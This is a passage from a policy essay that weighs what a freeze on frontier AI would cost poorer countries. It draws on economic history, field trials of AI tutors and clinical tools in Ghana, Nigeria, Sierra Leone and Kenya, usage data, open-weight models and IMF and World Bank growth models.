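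Each extra spindle that a region had in 1812 because of the blockade led to about three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. The better-protected regions also had higher industrial output per head into the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later.

This result calls for caution. France kept tariffs on British cotton after the wars, so its mills did not face free competition at home, although their exports grew. The economic history blogger pseudoerasmus (2016), in *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, points out that many of the "mechanised" spindles were still hand-powered and that French cotton was strikingly backward around 1860. Juhász, interviewed by Smith (2018) in *Testing the infant-industry argument*, warned against using the study to defend protection today, because companies can now move technology and people across borders much more easily.

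French industry needed protection from British yarn, but it also needed imported raw cotton and British knowledge. Much of the mills' expertise came from British engineers and workers whom French owners had recruited. Until 1843 Britain banned the export of spinning machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, much as the United States now restricts exports of advanced chips.

In South Korea, a more recent case, the government chose the industries. Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, studied the government's drive from 1973 to 1979 to build up steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. The government feared that American troops would leave and wanted the industrial base for an arms industry. It relied mainly on subsidised loans, with interest rates about five percentage points below the benchmark.

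Lane compared the targeted industries with the rest of Korean manufacturing from 1967 to 1986. The targeted industries' output grew over 100 percent more than the others', and their labour productivity ended up more than 15 percent higher. They were also 10 percentage points more likely to gain a comparative advantage in world markets. Many of the gains outlasted the policy, and industries that bought targeted products such as steel also grew.

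Foreign lenders had not expected this. In 1969 the World Bank helped block a Korean steel mill, having concluded that the country "had no comparative advantage in the production of steel". The Bank's present doubts about building AI in developing countries could also be wrong. However, Korea's planners chose steel partly because it was within their reach, while advanced weapons were not. For most middle-income countries, a national-language model is similarly within reach, but a frontier model is not.

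Lane measured what the drive did for the targeted industries and their customers, which leaves open whether Korea could have spent the money better. Other governments have done much worse with similar policies. *Manufacturing revolutions*, VoxDev's summary of the study, notes that industrial policies in Latin America and Africa have a poor reputation and that people seeking favours from the state often undermined them.

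Even so, the French and Korean cases support the claim that a capable latecomer loses something real if it is not allowed to build. They also show that some forms of AI restraint would do the opposite of protecting latecomers. Napoleon's blockade kept out the leader's product and left French mills free to expand. Under a cap below today's level, an Indian developer would face the leaders' existing models without the chance to learn how to surpass them.

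### What coal did

Most of coal's contribution to growth came from using it, though the comparison between climate policy and AI restraint treats coal as something a country can produce and AI as something it has to buy. Before coal, smelting iron usually required wood, and growing wood required land. The historian E. A. Wrigley estimated that English coal in 1800 supplied as much energy as 11 million acres of woodland, about a third of the area of England.

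In *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution*, Fernihough and O'Rourke (2021) tested how much coal mattered for growth. Regional income figures do not go back far enough, so they used the populations of European cities between 1300 and 1900. The Economics Observatory's *What can we learn from the role of coal* puts the number of cities at 2,180. Cities near coalfields grew no faster than others before 1750, but substantially faster afterwards. People might have searched harder for coal near large cities, so Fernihough and O'Rourke also used distance from Carboniferous rocks, which formed long before any cities existed.

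In a working paper, Fernihough and O'Rourke (2014) estimated that coal-using technologies explain around 60 percent of the growth in European city populations from 1750 to 1900. City size is only a rough guide to income, so this is not an estimate of coal's share of economic growth. They were measuring the effect of new machines and processes that used coal, which had been in the ground all along.

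Other economic historians think coal mattered much less. Gregory Clark and David Jacks calculated that Britain could have imported Baltic timber instead, at a cost of no more than 4 percent of GDP as late as the 1860s. The Economics Observatory describes their findings as speculative. Joel Mokyr pointed out that Ireland could import British coal. The coal cost Irish buyers 100 to 150 percent more, but outside metalworking this raised manufacturers' costs by at most 10 percent, and lower Irish wages should have more than offset the increase.

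Access is important on either view. If Fernihough and O'Rourke are right, a cheap general input can transform places that did not invent the machines that use it. The coalfields of Belgium, northern France and the Ruhr became centres of heavy industry using methods that mostly began in Britain. If Mokyr is right, an imported input can serve almost as well as a local one. But access may not be enough, since Ireland could buy coal and still did not industrialise.

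Imported AI could become an input of the same kind. A clothing exporter in Dhaka might use it to plan production, a clinic to read scans, and a bank to assess small loans. All three would still be local, and each would be worse off without it. Losing AI services would therefore be more like losing coal, whereas a ban on training frontier models is closer to a ban on making steam engines, which a mill owner could still buy from abroad.

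As the sceptic says, most poorer countries would lose access to AI rather than an AI industry, but that loss need not be smaller than the loss of coal. It could be just as large if AI became as widely useful as steam power and restraint kept these countries from using it. The sceptic is still right that an exemption allowing them to build AI would help them little, just as a right to build engines would have been little use to a mill owner who had no engineers and could no longer buy an engine.

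Coal was heavy and was used up as it burned, so factories saved money by moving close to the mine. A model's answer costs almost nothing to send, so a firm gains little from being near the data centre. Having the industry at home therefore matters less for using AI than it did for using coal. A better reason to want a domestic AI industry is security of supply, since a foreign company could cut off access to its models, whereas none could cut Belgium off from its own coal. But having coal at home did not guarantee lasting success. *Fickle Fossils* shows that coal regions with few cities before industrialisation adjusted less well when coal declined.

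Most proposals for restraint would also leave existing AI services running. A comparable treaty on steam engines in 1780 would have let people keep their engines but stopped engineers from improving them. British mines would have kept their pumps, but most other countries would have gained very little. Fernihough and O'Rourke summarise Robert Allen's argument that coal-using machines were at first profitable only where coal was cheap and labour expensive, then spread more widely as they became more efficient.

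A freeze on AI might do less harm, because companies could keep making today's models cheaper to run. But limits on chip research like those in the MIRI draft would slow the price declines that poorer users need most.

### A technology that may do the work itself

The machines in these studies needed people to run them, and those people learned from the work. According to Juhász, workers and mill owners in the British cotton industry made many improvements by trial and error, and this kind of learning is a large part of the argument for protecting young industries. If an AI system carries out a whole task, a firm may get the result without anyone learning how to do the work. Using the technology might then no longer prepare a country to produce anything more advanced.

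AI might instead spread much further than the car or the computer did. Poorer countries often used machines less because they lacked engineers, managers and technicians, and AI might be able to supply those skills. An AI tutor might even pass on some of the practical knowledge that Keller says people usually have to learn face to face. Economic history gives little basis for choosing between these outcomes. It is also a poor guide to wages, because low labour costs helped many latecomers sell abroad, and AI could weaken that advantage.

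AI could also make it harder for followers to catch up with leaders. British methods reached France through hired engineers, industrial spies and copied machines. If AI does most of the work of designing the next AI, a leading company will have fewer employees for rivals to hire and may publish less for them to copy. Its lead could then grow faster than Britain's did in cotton. In that case, a slowdown would give latecomers time to catch up but also delay the tools they hoped to use.

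## Trials and usage records: what access to AI gives poorer countries

Economic history suggests that using a technology can matter as much as making it, but it can't show what today's AI does for a pupil in Sierra Leone or a patient in Kenya. Researchers have run a fair number of trials of this in poorer countries, most of them since 2023. For each trial, we can ask whether people could keep the benefit under a freeze, meaning that nobody ever trains a general model more capable than today's. If they could, that benefit doesn't count as a loss from the freeze.

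### AI tutors in schools

The best-known early case is Rori, a maths tutor that pupils in Ghana use through a messaging app. In 2024 Henkel and colleagues published a trial with about 1,000 pupils in 11 schools, some of whom got a phone for an hour a week to use Rori. After eight months their scores were 0.36 standard deviations higher than the others', enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 64th percentile. Each additional pupil cost about $5 a year. Rori mostly sends lessons that people wrote in advance, so it relies little on general AI.

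*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a World Bank trial of an ordinary chatbot with 657 pupils, mostly about 15 years old, at nine public schools in Benin City, in Nigeria's Edo State. Those in the programme could attend twelve 90-minute English sessions after school over six weeks in mid-2024. They worked in pairs with the free version of Microsoft Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, while a teacher supplied the opening prompt and kept them on task. Pupils in the programme scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the control group on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, and about 0.23 higher on the English part. They also scored 0.21 higher on the regular end-of-year English exam, which covered far more than the sessions had.

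The programme cost $48 per pupil, and adding another pupil would have cost about $9. The control group got no extra lessons, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the chatbot rather than from up to 18 more hours of supervised English. Excluding one large school also reduces the effect to 0.16.

De Simone and colleagues equate the gain with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. That implies an ordinary year adds only about 0.15 standard deviations, so the comparison partly reflects how little pupils usually learn. They also project that a full year of the programme would add between 1.2 and 2.2 standard deviations. This projection assumes every session helps as much as the one before, and it looks far too optimistic compared with Rori's gain of 0.36 after eight months.

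A trial in Sierra Leone controlled better for extra time. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and Fab AI, reports on 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes. For eight weeks, half of the classes used Google's Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons, so both groups had the same amount of maths. Gemini ran in a mode that mostly asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. Pupils in the Gemini classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others (95 percent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49), so the true effect could be anything from negligible to very large.

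The effect varied widely around the average. Pupils who were already good at maths gained more, and the effect was about +0.35 in grade 8 but −0.08 in grade 7. Google was testing its own product, although it registered its analysis in advance and an outside firm wrote and marked the tests. The schools also had one device for every two pupils and a full-time monitor to charge and fix the devices, and a ministry would have to pay for both. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that Google is running more trials in other countries.

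Not every AI tutor helps pupils learn. Bastani's *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports on a trial in Turkish schools where pupils practised maths with GPT-4. Those with a plain chat interface solved 48 percent more practice problems than the control group, and those with a version designed for tutoring solved 127 percent more. But in an exam without AI, pupils who had used the plain version did 17 percent worse than the control group, while the tutoring version largely avoided this harm. A treaty that withdrew existing chatbots could therefore leave some users worse off than if they had never had them.

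### AI in clinics

The largest health studies come from Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and less training than doctors. Penda's tool, AI Consult, checks the officers' notes in the background and shows a red alert if it detects a serious problem, but the officer makes the decision.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Doctors who read the notes found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the AI group. When Penda called patients afterwards, 3.8 percent of the AI group and 4.3 percent of the others said they did not feel better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several of the researchers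 worked for Penda or OpenAI.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a later, stricter trial, which randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The tool again used GPT-4o (Michigan Public, 2026). Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the control group. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the data are compatible with anything from a 45 percent reduction to an 8 percent increase.

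The officers with AI did write better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. The model cost four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents, so the tool may have paid for itself. Michigan Public quotes a clinician who says the tool helped her catch a child's illness that she would have missed and that may need surgery. Such cases could be real but too rare for this trial to detect. Agweyu and colleagues mention simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to find a modest difference in rare events such as deaths.

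The results from Nigeria are more discouraging. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied 660 visits at two clinics in Kano. A community health worker examined each patient, drafted a care plan and revised it after reading a language model's comments. A doctor then examined the same patient independently and, for most of the visits, judged both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients. Academic doctors who only read the notes also preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement.

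The effect on laboratory testing was similarly mixed. The model's comments led health workers to drop 30 malaria tests that would have come back negative, which saved money. But the comments also led them to order 27 more tests for anaemia and 15 more for urinary infections, and one of each was positive. The health workers did not treat these conditions any more accurately than before.

In both countries, AI improved what clinicians wrote down more than it was shown to improve care. That is a reason for caution about studies that only grade answers, since better answers may not make patients healthier. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, collected 5,609 questions from community health workers in Rwanda and compared five models' answers with those of local clinicians. According to a summary by CHW Central (2026),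 the models generally gave better answers at far lower cost and did only slightly worse in the local language.

### Forecasts for farmers and advice for businesses

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to 38 million farmers by text message. A farmer who sows before the rains settle in can lose the seed. University of Chicago researchers made the forecasts by combining Google's NeuralGCM and a European weather model with India's historical rainfall records, according to the university's *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change*. They had tested candidate models on past seasons not used in training, and *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) reports skilful regional forecasts weeks ahead. The 2025 forecasts also correctly predicted a pause of about three weeks in the monsoon's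 progress. Google's model is to be used in 30 countries within two years, according to *India's AI monsoon predictions inspire investment*.

This is good evidence of accuracy, but it doesn't show how much larger the harvests were. An earlier randomised trial in the Indian state of Telangana, by Burlig and colleagues (2024), gives some indirect evidence of the benefit to farmers. It used a monsoon forecast made without these AI models, and farmers who received it changed how much they planted and spent, so an accurate forecast is probably worth something to them. Both weather models are narrow AI, which most proposals for restraint would not restrict.

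Business advice from AI has had less success. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues (2024) gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and the rest a standard business guide. After five months, the adviser had not changed revenue or profit on average. As in Sierra Leone, the people who started ahead benefited most. Entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing well gained roughly 15 percent, while those who had been struggling lost about 8 percent, apparently because they asked for help with harder problems.

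### Would the gains survive a freeze?

The table applies the test to each study. The last column assumes a much harsher treaty, under which states would withdraw every general model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit for new models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twenty times that much to train GPT-4.

| Study | AI used | Main result | Gain survives a freeze? | Gain survives withdrawal of large general models? |
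|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rori, Ghana | Mostly prewritten lessons | +0.36 SD in maths | Yes | Probably |
| Edo State, Nigeria | GPT-4 | +0.31 SD overall | Yes | No |
| Sierra Leone | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then 3.0 Pro | +0.26 SD in maths | Yes | No |
| Penda Health, Kenya | GPT-4o | Better notes, no clear effect on patients | Yes | No |
| Kano, Nigeria | A language model | Little or no improvement in care | No clear gain to lose | No clear gain to lose |
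| Kenyan entrepreneurs | GPT-4 | No average effect | Yes, for the stronger firms | No |
| Monsoon forecasts, India | Weather models | Accurate warning of a pause | Yes | Yes |

Every measured gain would survive a freeze, partly because researchers can only test models that exist. The table's last column is more informative. It shows that schools and clinics have come to use large general models for work that smaller tools could do only in part, so withdrawing those models would undo most of the gains.

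Penda's history shows how much a clinic can achieve without general AI. In 2019 and 2020 it added simple decision trees to its record system to remind clinicians of the guidelines for some common illnesses. Within a year, with other improvements also under way, adherence to those guidelines rose from about 40 percent to over 90 percent. The trees could not cover the variety of patients in a general clinic, so Penda turned to language models. But for a ministry with no decision support, a similar system might bring much of the same benefit, and no proposal for AI restraint would restrict it.

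For access to last through a freeze, somebody must also keep running the model. Companies regularly retire old models. OpenAI, for example, removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025. Schools rarely suffer from this today because a stronger model takes the old one's place. Under a freeze, a company would have no stronger model to offer, so it would have less reason to retire a popular one, but it could still stop offering it for free.

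### What no trial can measure

Trials can't test models that don't exist yet, so someone who thinks the next generation will transform health care in poor countries can accept every result above and still consider a freeze very harmful. But the trials can show where present models fall short, which gives some idea of where better ones might help.

Poor advice does not seem to have been the main problem at Penda. A panel of experts judged 92 percent of a sample of serious alerts to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of these cases, and the panel thought that most of their decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. Korom and colleagues argue that the critical bottleneck in health AI is now putting models to use rather than the models themselves, even though some of them work for a company that sells models.

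In the Kano study, by contrast, only 53 percent of the model's suggestions would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the doctor's, and 35 percent would have moved it further away. The health workers accepted about a third of the suggestions and did only slightly better than chance at picking the good ones. Giving the model the doctor's description of the patient helped a little. A stronger model would probably make fewer bad suggestions, which could matter most where no doctor is available to correct them.

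In Sierra Leone, the pupils who most needed help gained the least. Google and Fab AI suspect that low motivation and weak reading and digital skills hold these pupils back, and they do not expect a more accurate or articulate model to solve the problem without changes in how teachers use it. That seems right for the near future, although a model that could talk fluently with a child in Krio or Temne might partly make up for weak reading.

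Researchers could measure the value of recent progress more directly by randomly giving some clinics last year's model and others this year's. Penda's tool would suit such a trial, since its designers can swap one model for another. The Sierra Leone trial came close by accident when Gemini 3.0 Pro replaced 2.5 Pro after six weeks, but all the classes switched at about the same time, so none stayed on the older model for comparison. Clearly better results from the newer model would be a reason to expect losses from a freeze, though the trial wouldn't measure how much the next model would add.

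A clinic trial of this kind cannot measure some possible benefits or show how likely they are. If a future model helped a laboratory find a much more effective malaria vaccine, people in poorer countries would gain enormously without ever using the model. They would lose that benefit under a freeze, wherever the laboratory was.

### How much access is missing already

Low-income countries account for less than 1 percent of ChatGPT use, according to the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026). They have roughly 8 percent of the world's people, so the average person there uses ChatGPT less than about an eighth as much as the average person worldwide.

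Poor internet access explains only part of this. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated that 23 percent of people in low-income countries were online in 2025. Those people make up about 2.5 percent of the world's internet users. Even they therefore use ChatGPT less than half as much as internet users elsewhere. The gap may be narrowing, since *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that use was growing faster in lower-income countries than in rich ones.

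About 2.2 billion people are offline. Nearly all of them live in low- and middle-income countries, where they make up almost a third of the population. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. The tutoring trial in Edo State used schools that already had computer labs, and even these schools had power cuts and lost connections. Many more people in developing countries own a basic mobile phone than a smartphone, which is one reason India's forecasts could reach so many farmers by text message.

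Businesses appear to be doing better. The World Bank's 2026 survey work finds that AI use among firms in developing countries has surged and now matches the rate among American firms. But its broader comparisons still show developing countries lagging, and the kinds of jobs people do there explain only part of the gap. The gap is wider for more complex uses, and small firms trail large ones. A shop that occasionally asks a chatbot to write an advertisement counts as a user, so the usage rate probably overstates how much these firms gain.

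Firms that don't use AI mostly cite a lack of knowledge and high costs. Governments in poorer countries cite missing skills, poor connections and weak support for local languages. These governments also rely overwhelmingly on predictive AI, which is usually narrow and uses past data to estimate risks such as flooding. A freeze on general models would leave most of these obstacles, and most of the governments' current systems, in place.

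Giving more pupils access to an AI tutor can raise average scores more than improving the tutor. Suppose a tutor raises scores by 0.25 standard deviations but only 5 percent of a country's pupils can use it. The average gain across all pupils is then 0.0125 standard deviations. A new model that doubled the effect would raise this to 0.025, while bringing the existing tutor to half of all pupils would raise it to 0.125.

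Quality and reach are partly linked, though that comparison treats them as separate. Developers often distil large models into small, cheap ones, so progress at the frontier can later produce a tutor that runs offline on an ordinary phone. Better speech recognition in Hausa or Kinyarwanda would also extend reach. But under a freeze, developers could still do much of this work with today's large models, as long as the treaty allowed them to train small ones. The usage figures therefore suggest that, for the next few years, most people in low-income countries would gain more from electricity, phones and training than they would lose from a freeze. The figures are a weaker guide to middle-income countries, where many more people are already online.

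### Access that suppliers can withdraw

Poorer countries can lose access without any treaty. OpenAI and Anthropic only serve countries on their lists, which have left out China, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. These four have more than a fifth of the people in low- and middle-income countries, though nearly all of those people live in China, which has strong models of its own. In 2024 OpenAI began to block developers in unsupported countries who had been evading its rules. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies with majority owners in places such as China, wherever the companies operated. An Iranian clinic that wants to copy Penda's tool would have to use a different model.

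Companies can also withhold a model from almost everyone. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack computers. A bank or ministry outside the programme could not use it to look for security flaws in its own systems. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

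The restriction was therefore short, and it is hard to judge how much it harmed those left out. In June, Epoch AI concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that Mythos was a real advance at exploiting flaws but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Even so, the episode is a small example of one company's restraint. Anthropic had a serious safety reason, and the governments of the countries that had to wait had no part in deciding who got the model first.

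China may add its own restrictions. On 16 October 2026 its government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already made public, including through open-source releases, and promises simpler licences for future open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, ChinaTalk reported that month in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

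If China's officials grant those licences freely, little will change for a developer in Nairobi or Jakarta. If they don't, the main alternative to American services could become less reliable for developers in poorer countries. Either way, a country that opposes AI restraint because it wants secure access would still depend on the American and Chinese governments and a few companies.

### Open weights as insurance

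Open-weight models offer some protection, because downloaded copies keep working whatever the supplier does. The Rwandan study included two such models, DeepSeek R1 and Meditron-70B (a medical model adapted from one of Meta's). Penda's tool works with any sufficiently capable model, so Penda could switch to an open one if OpenAI cut it off, though it would have to test the replacement carefully.

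Running a large model costs much more than storing it. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up about 336 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap disk and in the memory of a server with eight H100 chips. Sixteen chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so such a server costs around $250,000. Spread over four years, that is about $171 a day, before electricity and staff. Penda sees roughly 1,000 patients a day, so its own server would cost about 17 cents per patient, compared with the four cents it paid for GPT-4o.

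A larger user would pay less per visit. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so if each chip sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second, the server could process about 11,000 tokens a second. At 20,000 tokens per visit, it could check more than 40,000 visits a day if they came at an even pace. A health ministry that shared one server among many clinics might therefore pay less than a cent per visit for the hardware. The insurance is affordable for a government or a large hospital group, but much less affordable for a single clinic with an unreliable power supply.

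The insurance also loses value as the downloaded model ages. Large improvements require a new base model, which somebody has to pay to train and then choose to give away. Companies publish weights to win customers, undercut rivals or gain influence, and they can stop when it no longer suits them, as Meta did with its strongest model.

Under a freeze, open models could improve only until they matched today's private ones, and they would do so fastest if the owners released their weights. A poorer country could reasonably ask for this in return for signing. But no one can recall published weights, and users can remove a model's safeguards, so a government worried about hacking or biological weapons would refuse to release the strongest models. It might agree more readily to release older models, which would be enough for the tutoring and clinical work in these trials, and to guarantee supervised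 access to the rest.

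## Economic models: what slower AI would cost or save

Trials can measure what a chatbot does for one school or clinic, but estimating what a whole country would lose if AI improved more slowly requires an economic model. In most recent models, poorer countries gain from AI, though less than rich ones. In some older models, machines that replace workers leave poorer countries worse off, so slower AI might spare those countries some losses.

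### From tasks to growth

Many estimates of AI's effect on productivity come from a short multiplication:

productivity gain = share of tasks AI could affect × share of those worth handing to AI × labour saved × labour's share of costs

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that 20 percent of tasks in the United States are exposed to AI, that 23 percent of those could be profitably automated within ten years, and that automating them would cut their labour costs by 27 percent. With labour at about 57 percent of costs, productivity rises by 0.7 percent over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same method with 60, 50 and 40 percent and got 6.8 percent. The tenfold difference comes entirely from these three inputs, which nobody has yet measured well.

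Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF paper, chose values between these two and extended the analysis to the whole world. They scaled the productivity gain in a benchmark country to fit each region:

regional gain = benchmark gain × (preparedness × exposure, relative to the benchmark) × access

Exposure is the share of workers whose jobs overlap heavily with what AI can do. Preparedness is an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation, on which the United States scores 0.77 and the low-income group 0.35. Access means being able to get the necessary chips, data and models. A region with half the benchmark's preparedness, two-thirds of its exposure and full access would get a third of the benchmark's productivity gain. Cerutti and colleagues then put these gains into a model of the world economy in which investment, trade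 and prices respond.

| Region | Extra GDP after ten years, high case | Extra GDP after ten years, low case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Other emerging economies, mainly in Asia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income group | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Rest of the world | 2.2% | 0.7% |

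The "low-income group" contains eight countries, including Bangladesh, Nigeria and Senegal, all of which the World Bank classes as lower-middle-income. Most of the poorest countries are in the last row, which has the smallest gains.

The difference between the two cases roughly shows the effect of slower AI. Moving from the high case to the low one costs the low-income group 1.8 percent of GDP and the United States 3.6 percent. Slower progress everywhere would therefore leave poorer countries worse off than faster progress would, but it would also narrow the gap that AI opens between them and the United States.

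In another scenario, Cerutti and colleagues halved AI access only for low-income countries and for emerging economies other than China, as might happen under export restrictions. Those countries' GDP gains fell by about one percentage point on average, while rich countries' gains hardly changed. The poorer countries kept more than half of their gains, presumably because they still traded with countries that AI was making richer. A treaty that shut non-members out of AI services would resemble this scenario more than a general slowdown.

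### What the estimates assume about adoption

The IMF's most quoted figure for Africa is a gain of about 4 percent of GDP over a decade. *Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), the source of the figure, treats it as the upper end of what sub-Saharan Africa could achieve with AI. To reach it, AI would have to spread faster and into more sectors, and governments would have to fix much of what now holds it back, such as unreliable electricity and a shortage of skills. The paper estimates that AI would raise the region's productivity by only 0.2 percent over the decade under current conditions. An IMF article republished by IPS (2026) gives the same figure for GDP and calls it "little more than a rounding error".

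Most of the difference between 0.2 and 4 percent therefore depends on what happens in Africa. About four-fifths of the region's jobs have little exposure to existing AI, largely because so many people farm or work in informal services. A model that could advise farmers well in their own languages might expose more of those jobs to AI.

The World Bank also bases its growth projections on current rates of adoption. In its most optimistic case, AI raises developing countries' potential growth during the 2020s from 4.1 to 4.9 percent a year, and advanced economies' from 1.2 to 3.6 percent. Potential growth is the fastest an economy can sustain without fuelling inflation. The Bank attributes about two-thirds of the difference in productivity gains between the two groups to lower adoption in developing countries and the rest to lower exposure.

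The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) includes scenarios that are more optimistic for poorer countries because they assume the same productivity gains there as in rich ones. Productivity growth rises by 0.6 percentage points a year in the first scenario and by 1 point in the second. In the third, the world repeats its fastest decade of productivity growth on record. The Bank calls these upper bounds, and they are probably far too high for most low-income countries. The scenarios leave out how AI spreads, what investment it needs and what happens to workers.

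The Bank's scenarios for 2035 suggest that adoption matters more than technical progress. Rapid technical progress would roughly quadruple the share of jobs exposed to AI in poorer countries, while rapid adoption would increase the share of people using AI nearly twentyfold. This comparison exaggerates the importance of adoption, because adoption starts from a very low base and the Bank assumes that poorer countries catch up by 2055. Still, like the studies of earlier technologies, the scenarios suggest that slow adoption at home would cost most poorer countries more than a moderate delay in frontier AI development.

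### Jobs that AI might replace or improve

In a press release for its 2026 report, the World Bank (2026) gives these estimates for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code:

| Share of existing jobs | Low- and middle-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| At risk of automation | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Could become more productive | 16.2% | 18.7% |

Poorer countries therefore have 3.6 jobs that AI could improve for each one it might replace, compared with 1.3 in rich countries. On this count alone, restraint seems likely to do poorer countries more harm than good, because it would deny help to more workers than it would protect.

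In the report's foreword, Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, gives a different figure for rich countries. He writes that AI could automate more than a third of jobs in high-income economies and less than a tenth in developing ones. The figure for developing economies is consistent with 4.5 percent, but the one for high-income economies is far above 14.2 percent. Adding the jobs that AI could make more productive raises the total only to 32.9 percent, just under a third. Gill doesn't name the measure he used, so the discrepancy remains unexplained.

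Different ways of measuring exposure can produce gaps of this size. The IMF counts an occupation as highly exposed if it scores above the median, then divides the exposed jobs by whether AI is likely to replace or assist the worker. Using this method, Schindler and colleagues find that 13 percent of jobs in sub-Saharan Africa are at significant risk of replacement, compared with 30 to 32 percent in Europe and the Americas. The African figure is nearly three times the World Bank's estimate for all developing countries. The World Bank uses scores for 3,123 tasks and treats only the most exposed jobs as candidates for automation.

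Neither measure forecasts unemployment. A clerk in Lagos may do work that AI could do, yet keep the job for years because the employer lacks reliable internet or because the clerk's wages are low. Both measures also depend on the assumption that a job involves much the same tasks in Lagos as in London.

### When machines compete with cheap labour

Job counts leave out effects through trade and investment, which account for most of the harm in the pessimistic models. In 2020 Cristian Alonso and four colleagues at the IMF published a model of one rich region and one poor one, in which "robots" (their broad term for AI and other automation) can replace workers. In the model, better robots widen the gap between the regions in three ways.

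Firms in the rich region use more robots because wages there are higher, so they gain more when robots improve. For example, a $50,000 machine that does one person's work would earn back 80 percent of its price each year where the annual wage is $40,000, but only 8 percent where it is $4,000.

These higher returns draw investment out of the poor region, whose output can fall for a time. Finally, if robots mainly replace unskilled workers, the goods those workers make become cheaper. The poor region specialises in those goods, so its exports buy fewer imports. Cerutti and colleagues cite the paper's 2022 version for the finding that GDP in developing countries could decline.

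In 2021, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warned more broadly that AI could undo much of what developing countries had gained from joining the world economy. New technology may reduce the need for the labour and natural resources that many of these countries sell, while a few firms in rich countries collect most of the profits. Their remedies include steering innovation towards technologies that keep workers in demand, which differs from slowing AI in general.

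Most later studies predict that AI will widen the gap between rich and poor countries because poorer countries will gain less, not because they will lose outright. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), an OECD paper, attributes this partly to poorer countries having few knowledge-intensive services. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), likewise finds that industries relying on knowledge and skilled labour gain most. *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (2026), a later BIS bulletin, finds that the effects vary widely among emerging economies and that preparedness is a key factor.

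In Cerutti and colleagues' model, money flows in the opposite direction from Alonso's. AI makes services such as health care and education cheaper in rich countries, which lowers the real value of their currencies and raises their net exports. This outweighs the effect of their higher investment, so rich countries lend more to the rest of the world, or borrow less from it.

That result does not refute the pessimists, who worried that AI would replace workers, because Cerutti and colleagues assume it never does so directly. In their model, AI only makes each region's workers and capital more productive. Alonso's model may exaggerate the harm if AI mostly helps people do their jobs. The disagreement is largely about whether AI will replace workers or help them, and the answer may differ between a nurse and a call-centre agent.

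Some evidence suggests that AI favours the owners of capital. The World Bank cites a European study in which each doubling of a region's AI innovation lowered workers' share of income by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points, from an average of 52 percent. Investment is also shifting towards AI. Data centres received more than a fifth of the world's spending on new foreign-owned projects in 2025, mostly in advanced economies, although Brazil, Thailand, India and Malaysia were among the ten leading destinations.

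### Call centres and outsourced services

India and the Philippines have built large export industries by doing office work for companies abroad. Outsourcing employs about 1.3 million people in the Philippines, many of them in call centres. The work requires English and a reliable internet connection but relatively little capital, which makes it one of the few ways for a poorer country to sell services to rich ones. General AI also does this kind of work well.

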